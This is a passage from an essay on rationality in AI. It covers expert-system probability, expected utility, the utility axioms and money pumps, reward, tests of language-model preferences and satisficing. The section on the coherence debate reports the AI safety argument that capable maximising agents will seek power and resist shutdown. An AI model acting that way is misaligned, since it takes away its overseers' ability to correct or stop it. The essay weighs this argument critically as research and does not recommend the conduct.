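Few researchers followed the bare rule. Even McCarthy and Hayes expected heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick out the most useful inferences. Doyle complained that hardly anyone had defined "useful". Researchers who wanted a formal theory had only logic, and some who rejected logic thought they had to give up formal theories too. Doyle proposed treating a heuristic as a method for raising the expected utility of reasoning.

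On this view, logic describes what is possible and economics prescribes which possibility to choose. The monkey's planner already worked this way. Its symbolic part ruled out plans such as grabbing the bananas from across the room, and it then used utilities to choose box B. Goals are still useful, because a short list of them directs an agent's attention better than a utility for every conceivable circumstance. Doyle and Michael Wellman suggested that a goal is a condition the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal.

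Doyle is right that soundness cannot rank inferences, but that doesn't show that expected utility should rank them. A fixed order of priorities, or a rule that stops at the first acceptable answer, would also favour some inferences over others. Doyle chose expected utility because he saw no other theory of usefulness that was as precise as logic. He conceded that it requires far more probabilities and preferences than a real agent has, and that it is as purely formal as logic. An agent cannot use it to identify useful reasoning without realistic utilities and estimates of what the reasoning will achieve, and working these out also takes time.

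### The dispute over probability

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, which many builders of expert systems tried to do without. Expert systems were programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field, and these builders wrote the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The best-known example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its rules had certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 that showed how strongly evidence counted against or in favour of a conclusion. PROSPECTOR, which helped geologists find mineral deposits, used a scheme closer to probability. The developers of both programs saw their methods as approximations to a probabilistic ideal that they thought they could not achieve.

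Henrion and colleagues explain that the approximation went wrong by ignoring how common each disease was. A certainty factor was supposed to measure how much the evidence changes belief in a disease, so MYCIN's treatment recommendations in effect assumed that all infections were equally common. But prevalence can matter a great deal. Mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, but mononucleosis is much more common. If two diseases fit the evidence equally well and one is 50 times as common as the other, the odds are still 50 to 1 after the test.

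Rules also work poorly when one explanation makes another less likely. Suppose that on a given day a person has a 10% chance of a cold and, independently, a 10% chance of an allergy attack. Either one always causes sneezing, and nothing else does. The chance of sneezing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so someone who is sneezing has a cold with probability 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If we then learn that the person is having an allergy attack, the probability of a cold falls back to 10%. A rule for inferring a cold from sneezing cannot make this correction by itself. One could add a rule for each such case, but these would be instructions for how to reason, and the rules were supposed to contain only medical knowledge.

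This undermined one of the main attractions of rules, that a programmer could add or delete one without changing the others. Doing so is safe in ordinary logic, but uncertain conclusions depend on what else is known, as the sneezing example shows.

Some supporters of certainty factors argued that people do not reason by the laws of probability, so alternatives to probability might be better models of human thinking. Henrion and colleagues answered that there was almost no evidence for this, and that an expert system should improve on human reasoning, as a pocket calculator improves on mental arithmetic. The second reply is stronger because it would hold even if certainty factors did describe human thinking well.

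Another objection was that probabilities require more data than anyone has. This objection assumes that a probability is a frequency in a long series of similar cases. If a probability is instead a degree of belief, an expert can estimate it with little data and revise it as data arrive. Peter Cheeseman, one of the most outspoken defenders of probability in the 1980s, relied on this interpretation. He also suggested filling the gaps in an expert's estimates by the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to what is known. If nothing is known about a die, for example, each face gets a probability of one sixth.

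These arguments did not reduce the number of probabilities that a program needs. Belief networks, which Judea Pearl did much to develop and which his 1988 book made widely known, often did. A belief network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows showing which facts directly influence which others. In a network about sneezing, one arrow runs from "cat nearby" to "allergy attack", and two more run from "allergy attack" and "cold" to "sneezing". The probability of any complete combination of facts is then a product of smaller pieces:

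$$P(\text{cat}, \text{cold}, \text{allergy}, \text{sneezing}) = P(\text{cat})\,P(\text{cold})\,P(\text{allergy} \mid \text{cat})\,P(\text{sneezing} \mid \text{cold}, \text{allergy})$$

Without independence assumptions, specifying the probabilities of four yes-or-no facts takes 15 numbers. The network takes eight, and the saving grows quickly as a network gets larger, provided that each fact has only a few direct influences. Unlike "Idiot's Bayes", it allows a patient to have two diseases at once, and its builder can see and change every assumption about which facts are independent. It also supports inference in either direction, from a disease to its likely symptoms or from symptoms to their likely causes. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988), in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, credited the renewed interest in decision theory to such representations and to recent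 analyses of the limits of older AI methods.

Researchers who returned to probability still needed a reason to adopt expected utility, because a program can reason with probabilities and choose by some other rule. Sproull had already complained that MYCIN did not represent value, such as how a wrong diagnosis would affect the patient or what a laboratory test would cost. Instead, the certainty factors mixed some of the doctors' caution about missing a serious disease with how likely the disease was.

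It is better to keep the probability of a diagnosis separate from the utility of the possible outcomes. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a dangerous infection, which would reduce utility by 100 units if left untreated. The treatment always works, but its side effects reduce utility by 2 units. Withholding treatment has an expected loss of 10 units, compared with 2 for treating, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably not infected. Influence diagrams support this reasoning by adding decisions and a utility to a belief network. Henrion and colleagues describe one for a patient with heart disease who may have an artery scan and then bypass surgery, and whose utility depends on length of life, quality of life and cost.

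### How the standard became usual

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's leading textbook and presented AI as the design of rational agents. The book contrasts this aim with imitating human thought or behaviour and with reasoning correctly. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi summarise the 2022 edition, an agent behaves rationally if it acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. Correct inference is one way to do this, but there are others. They add that behaviour is usually easier to assess than reasoning because it can be observed. The textbook describes perfect rationality as unrealistic in most environments.

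Most agents make a series of choices, each of which affects the next. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a numerical reward for each step. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. The value of a state *s* is the highest expected total reward that the agent can obtain from there on:

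$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \right]$$

The first term is the expected reward for taking action *a*, and the sum is the expected value of the state that follows. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

The hungry monkey fits this equation if we suppose that another box as good as B is always available and that a collapsed box leaves no mess. Let *V* be the value of being hungry, and leave out discounting. Each attempt costs 69 and has a 0.8 chance of bringing food worth 195. Otherwise the monkey is hungry again and in the same position as before:

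$$V = -69 + 0.8 \times 195 + 0.2V$$

The solution is *V* = 108.75. Feldman and Sproull used the same equation to calculate the most that any backup plan could add, and their table lists the rounded value, 109, for box B.

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually does not know the probabilities and has to learn from the rewards it receives. Suppose the monkey estimates the value of trying a box like B, and after each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, which is 126 for a success and −69 for a failure. If the estimate starts at 0, one success raises it to 12.6. After many attempts it will fluctuate around 87, the expected utility in the table, even though the monkey was never told that four boxes in five are wooden. To learn about the other boxes, the monkey must sometimes try one that looks worse. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give such exploration as an example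 of behaviour that looks irrational but serves to increase reward.

Maximising an expected sum of rewards is narrower than maximising expected utility. Feldman and Sproull pointed out that a sum of costs and benefits cannot represent risk aversion. A cautious monkey might prefer a certain gain of 80 to the gamble on box B, whose average gain is 87. To represent that preference, the designer has to apply a function to the total that makes each extra unit count for less as the total rises.

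This approach probably appealed to researchers partly because a single number gives them something to train a program on and a simple way to compare it with others. That is a good reason to use one when designing a program, but it is not evidence that people choose in the same way, or that they should.

### Calculation and judgement

The move from Shannon's "judgement" to numerical scores is part of a larger history. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston and four other historians describe how American social scientists and strategists redefined rationality during the Cold War as following formal rules that a machine could in principle apply. An older idea of reason had included judgement about when a rule was suitable. AI fits this history only in part. Its founders also wanted rules that a machine could apply, but mostly for handling symbols. The wider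 turn to expected utility came in the 1980s, as the period these historians study was ending.

Using expected utility does not remove the need for judgement. Henrion and colleagues describe decision analysis, the practical application of decision theory, as replacing one hard judgement about what to do with several easier ones about probabilities and preferences, which are then combined by arithmetic. The patient considering heart surgery still has to judge how much a longer life is worth compared with a more comfortable one. Henrion and colleagues also think that a better understanding of the problem is more useful than the numbers or even the recommendation. It is reasonable to expect this benefit when a doctor and a patient can discuss the figures together. It is harder to expect it from a reinforcement learning system, because the designer usually sets the rewards before the system acts,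 and the people it affects may never see them.

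## Whether a rational agent must have a utility function

A designer who sets an agent's rewards gives it a utility function from outside. According to a well-known argument, the designer has little choice, because any rational agent must act as if it had one. The argument has three steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences obey four axioms, which von Neumann and Morgenstern made famous.
2. For any preferences that obey the axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.
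3. A designer should therefore build an expected-utility maximiser, and a capable enough agent will become one even if nobody designs it that way.

The middle step is an undisputed mathematical theorem. People disagree about whether rationality requires its axioms and what the theorem implies for real machines.

### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The examples below use apples, bananas and chocolate, as in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

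- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It may like an apple and a banana equally, but it may not be without any view of how they compare.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, it likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same flip for a banana or chocolate, however biased the coin is.
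- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, there is some biased coin that makes it indifferent between a certain banana and a flip for the apple or the chocolate.

People's choices seem to fit continuity even when one of the outcomes is terrible, although the axiom looks doubtful in such cases. Most people would deny that they would risk death for a euro, but they will cross a busy road to save a euro, so they seem to accept the risk when it is small enough.

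To illustrate the theorem, suppose an apple has utility 1, chocolate has utility 0, and the agent is indifferent between a banana and a lottery that yields an apple 60% of the time and chocolate otherwise. The banana then has utility 0.6. If another lottery offers equal chances of a banana and chocolate, independence implies that the agent doesn't mind if we replace the banana with the 60% lottery. The agent then has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of an apple and otherwise gets chocolate, and 0.3 is also the expected utility. Every lottery over the three snacks can be reduced to some chance of an apple in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the greater chance.

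The theorem also works in reverse. If an agent's preferences break even one axiom, no utility function represents them in this way.

### Money pumps

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up paying for nothing. The clearest case is circular preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who chooses less sugar whenever she cannot taste a difference. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

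Gustafsson's main example is a professor in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. A corrupt dean charges him $20 each time to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, the assistant one for the associate one, and the associate one for the full one. The professor ends up with his original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

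This version fails if the professor knows what is coming. He can see that he would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would return him to his original post with less money. He prefers being an assistant professor to that, so he accepts the first swap and refuses the second. He has paid for a post he prefers, and nobody has exploited him.

Gustafsson answers by having the dean ask for the bribe first. In this version the dean makes up to three offers, and the talks end as soon as the professor accepts one.

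| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays $20 and keeps the full professorship | Hears offer 2 | Accepts, because he would otherwise become an associate professor |
| 2 | Becomes an associate professor | Hears offer 3 | Would accept, because he would otherwise become an assistant professor |
| 3 | Becomes an assistant professor | Keeps the full professorship for free | Would accept |

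The professor knows the dean's plans in full, yet he pays $20 for a post he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. He can avoid this loss only by changing his preferences.

Gustafsson assumes that rationality cannot depend on luck, so preferences that would lead to a knowing loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however rarely people meet such deans. This argument is reasonable as a norm, but it is less useful to a designer, who loses nothing by leaving cyclic preferences in a machine that will never receive such offers. It is weaker still as a prediction of how agents will behave, because money pumps can remove cycles only from an agent that encounters the pumps and can learn from its losses.

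### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is harder to defend. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The owner may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg with the dollar, just as she would prefer the larger of two pots of money if a dollar were added to one of two equal pots. A lack of preference that persists despite the extra dollar is called a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

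A dealer can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the woman owns the egg. The dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then offers to swap the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

However, she does not have to make both trades. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that one likes less than something one has already turned down. Once the woman has given up the egg, she therefore keeps the album instead of taking the egg back at a loss. This does not go against her preferences either, because she does not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

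The policy never makes an agent take something she likes less than an available alternative, provided she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it forbade option X because she had earlier turned down a better option W, and the only other option, Y, were worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than W. Everything still open to her would then be worse than W, so if she had looked ahead, she would have kept W and never faced this choice.

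Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because he thinks only the options still available should matter. Once the woman has given up the egg, it is a sunk cost, and she has no more reason than before to favour the album over the egg minus a dollar. He concludes that making the first swap was a mistake, whatever she does next, and he bases his case for completeness on this.

Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether ideal reasoners may take account of options they have lost. This question matters much less for a machine, because a designer can make it keep a record of what it has turned down. Thornley's policy is therefore a good answer to the claim that advanced machines will be forced to have complete preferences.

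But the policy relies on transitive strict preferences. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle, which forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse than it. If Doody is right, an agent that accepts this principle loses the guarantee.

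### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| Q | Nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| R | €1 million | €1 million | Nothing |
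| S | Nothing | €5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose P over Q, because P makes them rich for certain, but S over R, because a 10% chance of €5 million seems better than an 11% chance of €1 million. No utility function allows both choices. Write *U*(0), *U*(1) and *U*(5) for the utilities of winning nothing, €1 million and €5 million. Preferring P to Q requires

$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0)$$

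and preferring S to R requires the reverse. The table shows why. P and Q give the same prize for tickets 12–100, and so do R and S. If we cover up the last column, the choice between P and Q is identical to the choice between R and S.

The statistician Leonard Savage at first made the popular choices himself. He then laid out the gambles in a table by ticket, decided that choosing S had been an error, and switched to R. This reply is persuasive for anyone who, like Savage, sees the table as a reason to switch, but it does not show that someone who studies the table and keeps both choices is irrational.

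One defence of the popular choices is that drawing ticket 1 is worse under Q than under S, because under Q the player has given up a certain million and will regret it. If we count "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility, the choices no longer violate independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed another defence, which accepts that the choices violate independence. On this view, a rational agent may care about how a gamble's prizes are spread as well as about each prize separately, and may give extra weight to the worst prizes.

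A violation of independence can also cost money. Suppose a player holds gamble S and knows that, if one of tickets 1–11 comes up, someone will offer him a certain million before revealing which ticket it is. If he values certainty highly enough, he would accept. At the start, however, holding S and later accepting the offer amounts to holding R, which he likes less than S. He will therefore pay a euro now to have the offer withdrawn, although he could have kept S for free by refusing the offer when it came. Gustafsson thinks that money pumps establish independence, though for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. But this player could avoid the loss by planning to refuse the offer and sticking to that plan, much as the owner of the egg did. To rule this out, Gustafsson must again insist that past plans and lost options have no bearing on the present choice.

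### What a utility function shows about an agent

If an agent obeys all four axioms, the theorem guarantees that a utility function fits its preferences, but the agent need not contain that function. The same utility function describes a machine that looks up each choice in a stored table and a machine that calculates expected utilities, as long as both make the same choices. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to change what the machine does, because only the calculating machine contains a utility function to edit.

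A utility function may also fit an agent's behaviour without giving us any information about it. We can assign utility 1 to every complete history of observations and actions in which the agent always acts as its program dictates, and 0 to all others. The agent then maximises expected utility whatever its program is, at least if the program never acts at random. Even the professor who keeps paying the dean maximises a utility function of this kind, one that is highest for histories in which he pays whenever the dean asks. Newell's complaint that a utility function already contains the choices it is meant to explain is fair in this case.

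Saying that an agent maximises utility is informative only if we limit what counts as a different outcome. If only posts and money count, the professor cannot be maximising utility. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. He imagines someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but the person may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent may care about cowardice, but not merely about which alternative was available. The rule is sensible, but it requires a view about what is worth caring about before we can tell whether someone's preferences are consistent. Whether regret can reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility also depends on whether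 a rational agent may care about regret.

### When a goal can be expressed as reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, not just a utility for each history, and the rewards have to add up to that utility. According to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly when this is true.

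They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. The four axioms already provide a utility for each history, so one could define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they need a fifth axiom. Let *t* be a single step, and let *tA* mean that step followed by the future *A*. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for any two futures *A* and *B*,

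$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where the discount γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. In other words, putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount γ for each step such that, for every history *h*,

$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

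For example, if a step has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, and the history after it is worth 10, the whole history is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The discount can differ from step to step, unlike the single discount factor in the usual Markov decision process.

Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should post a letter exactly once. A future in which it posts the letter is better than one in which it doesn't if it has just waited, but worse if it has just posted the letter. The earlier step reverses the preference, so no reward of this kind can express the goal. Adding whether the letter has been posted to the robot's observations solves the problem.

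A similar problem affects goals that penalise variability. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first result, so that the total is always 1. This policy requires the agent to remember the first result.

A goal with a constraint can violate the original axioms. Suppose a self-driving taxi should earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 kWh a day on average. Plan A earns €100 a day and uses 10 kWh. Plan B earns €150 but uses 12 kWh, which is over the limit, so the taxi prefers A. Plan C earns €60 and uses 8 kWh. If the taxi follows C on half of its days and A on the rest, it earns €80 and uses 9 kWh a day on average. If it follows B on the rest instead, it earns €105 and uses 10 kWh, which is within the limit. The taxi therefore prefers B to A when each is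 combined with C, even though it prefers A to B on their own, and this violates the independence axiom.

The taxi's preferences make sense, since an average limit is meant to let heavy and light days balance out. A designer could restore independence by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each unit of energy used, but that would no longer cap the taxi's average use. A designer can use the theorem to identify which goals of this kind need more memory and which need something other than a single sum of rewards. The theorem does not settle whether such goals are irrational or whether reward is too limited to express them.

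### The coherence debate

AI safety researchers have used the axioms to predict what advanced machines will be like. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. Others added that capable agents will not let themselves be exploited and will therefore become maximisers. Many of these researchers expect such agents to acquire power and resources and to resist being shut down, so the argument has been part of the case that advanced AI is dangerous.

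Those who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems", but Thornley checked these theorems and found none that supports the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar ones by Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions but do not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that an agent must maximise some expected utility to avoid policies that another policy beats, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

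A defender can reply that money-pump arguments supply the missing assumptions. The main obstacle to this reply is Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences. Avoiding cycles also does not guarantee transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about how A compares with C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

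Thornley is right that the prediction does not follow from a theorem, but this does not show that advanced agents will have incomplete preferences. Developers may train them on a single reward, or find that agents with fewer gaps in their preferences are more useful. Either would be a reason to expect something close to a utility function, without relying on money pumps. How close depends on the particular system and how people train it.

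Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that human values can be impossible to compare on one scale, that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that the theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. They want designers to make an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, rather than match someone's preferences, and they want the people affected to agree on those standards. This is attractive for roles with well-understood duties, such as a doctor's or a lawyer's. But duties can conflict, and a machine that has to act will then need some way to set priorities. A utility function could do this, although a fixed order of duties or a question to the user might also be enough.

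### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, so these models are a good test of whether one appears anyway. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

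They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers varied, they treated each utility as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. If *d* is the mean for *x* minus the mean for *y*, and *v* is the sum of the two variances, a model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For instance, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

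The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

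The most widely reported result in "Utility Engineering" concerned human lives. The paper fitted a model's utility for saving *N* people from a given country with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*, then used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. If two countries have *a* = 1 and their values of *b* differ by 2.3, then ten lives from the country with the lower *b* have the same utility as one life from the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

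*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but used rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. Developers may have trained the model to answer neutrally, so this does not prove that it has no leanings. But a leaning that appears only when the model has to choose is poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one. The original question also asks which of two states of the world the model prefers, without stating that the people in the other option will die, so the model may have been picking the more welcome piece of news. The forced-choice pattern seems to persist in newer models. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* later tested them with a similar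 method and found only one model that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

Several studies in 2026 tested whether the fitted utilities hold beyond the original questions. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Against the same alternative, a model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fail this test because the fifth is lower than the fourth.

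On average, only 59.5% of these seven-point curves passed, although the models ranked the seven versions correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models were more coherent, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did better than the largest. Letting the models reason before answering helped more than increasing their size, and raised the smallest model's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%.

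The test is strict, since a single small dip fails the whole curve. If the six steps in a curve were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps went in the right direction. But a flat curve also passes, so a model can score well by ignoring the differences between versions. The models' preferences are therefore more orderly than the pass rate suggests, but less orderly than the original study implied.

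Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined a practical use of such preferences, in which a program asks a language model what a described user would pay for something. Suppose two flights both cost $200, and a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for the first and $250 for the second. It should then estimate that the second flight must become $50 cheaper before the user is indifferent between them. Across six models, in examples with flights, apartments and hotels, the two kinds of answer disagreed by large amounts that did not average out. The judgements are about a user's preferences, not the model's own, but their inconsistency matters to a designer who plans to fit a utility function to them and let a program act on it.

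Even when a model's choices are consistent, they may have little to do with how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the work won. If the utilities acted as incentives, a model should have written better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who did not know the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

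The judges could detect differences in effort, since 76.8% of the time they preferred work written after a plain instruction to try hard. The sponsor also affected the models' work, which got worse when the prize was plainly harmful. The result therefore counts against the idea that the fitted rankings are general goals, though a model might still act on them when choosing what to do rather than how well to do it.

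In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their play in strategic games. In the games, the models showed less concern for others and for the environment than their answers suggested, and favoured their own payoffs more strongly than the fitted utilities predicted. To predict what a model will do in a negotiation, one should therefore fit a utility function to its behaviour in negotiations rather than to its answers to a questionnaire.

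## Satisficing: stopping at an option that is good enough

An agent with coherent preferences still has to find the option it prefers most, which may take more knowledge and calculation than it can manage. Simon built his account of choice around this difficulty. His 1955 paper begins with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable and orderly preferences, and can calculate which of his possible actions is best. The theory requires him to foresee every outcome of each action and to be able to compare any two outcomes. To maximise expected utility, he also needs to know the probability of each outcome.

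Simon saw no evidence that people can or do perform these computations when making complex choices. He wanted a standard of rational choice that fits the information and computing capacity creatures actually have. He argued that a theory of choice should treat a creature's limits on thinking like its top running speed, as restrictions on what it can do.

Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The standard is called the aspiration level, a term from psychology. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs survey more than sixty years of research on the idea in *Satisficing* (2022). They note that Simon left the method unnamed in 1955 and introduced the word "satisficing" a year later.

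### The house seller

The simplest version of satisficing replaces the utility function with a payoff of 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for unsatisfactory ones. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. He takes the first offer of at least $15,000. He doesn't have to work out how much better $25,000 would be than $16,000, or how likely he is to receive either.

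One objection is that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both prices are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before he hears the next. He then has to choose between $16,000 and whatever may come later, not between $16,000 and $25,000. (If several buyers bid on the same day, he takes the highest bid, provided it meets his standard.) Simon also argued that two values may be a fair approximation if extra money matters much less to the seller above a certain price. This second reply doesn't apply to a seller who values every extra dollar, but the first still does.

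When actions have several possible outcomes, Simon's rule is to look for one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. He thought chess players do something similar when they look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does. He tried the method on two positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

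Outside chess, this rule has the same weakness as the logical standard, since few actions guarantee a satisfactory outcome. In a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon listed two looser rules that he left out of the published version. Under one, an action is acceptable if its expected payoff reaches a set level, and under the other, if the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome is low enough. An agent using either rule could choose a taxi that is almost certain to arrive in time, but it would need probabilities.

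Satisficing can also handle values with no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige can set a standard for each and accept a job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. But this rule rejects a job that pays €100 less than the standard, however good the job is otherwise. The rule resembles Newell's principle of satisfying all of one's goals at once, except that Simon's chooser can lower a standard when no option meets them all.

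### Aspirations that rise and fall

Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. Lowering aspirations makes it likely that the search will eventually end. Raising them leaves fewer options that qualify, so the choice among them matters less.

A persistent chooser may instead keep the standard and look for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to a very large profit or to ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not calculate. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options provided and tried to invent safer ones. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, say that Simon's distinction between the options that exist and those a person considers stimulated economic research on "limited consideration".

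How well a modest standard works depends on the surroundings, the subject of Simon's 1956 paper. The paper describes a simple organism that needs only food. It wanders until it sees some and then goes to it, without comparing one meal with another. Suppose each move brings 1,000 new places into view, one place in 10,000 contains food, and the organism can search for 100 moves before it starves. The chance of seeing no food on one move is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The chance of seeing none in 100 moves is 0.905¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. The organism does well with almost no intelligence because food is plentiful relative to its needs. If food were 100 times rarer, the organism would starve about nine times in ten.

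### What it takes to find the best threshold

A search with known odds shows how much a poorly chosen aspiration can cost. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that each look at an offer costs 2. He can keep looking for as long as he likes but cannot return to an offer he has refused. If he accepts the first offer of at least *a*, he needs 100/(100 − *a*) looks on average, and the offer he accepts averages (100 + *a*)/2. His average net result is therefore

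$$N(a) = \frac{100 + a}{2} - \frac{200}{100 - a}$$

| Aspiration | Average number of looks | Average cost of looking | Average accepted offer | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 40 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

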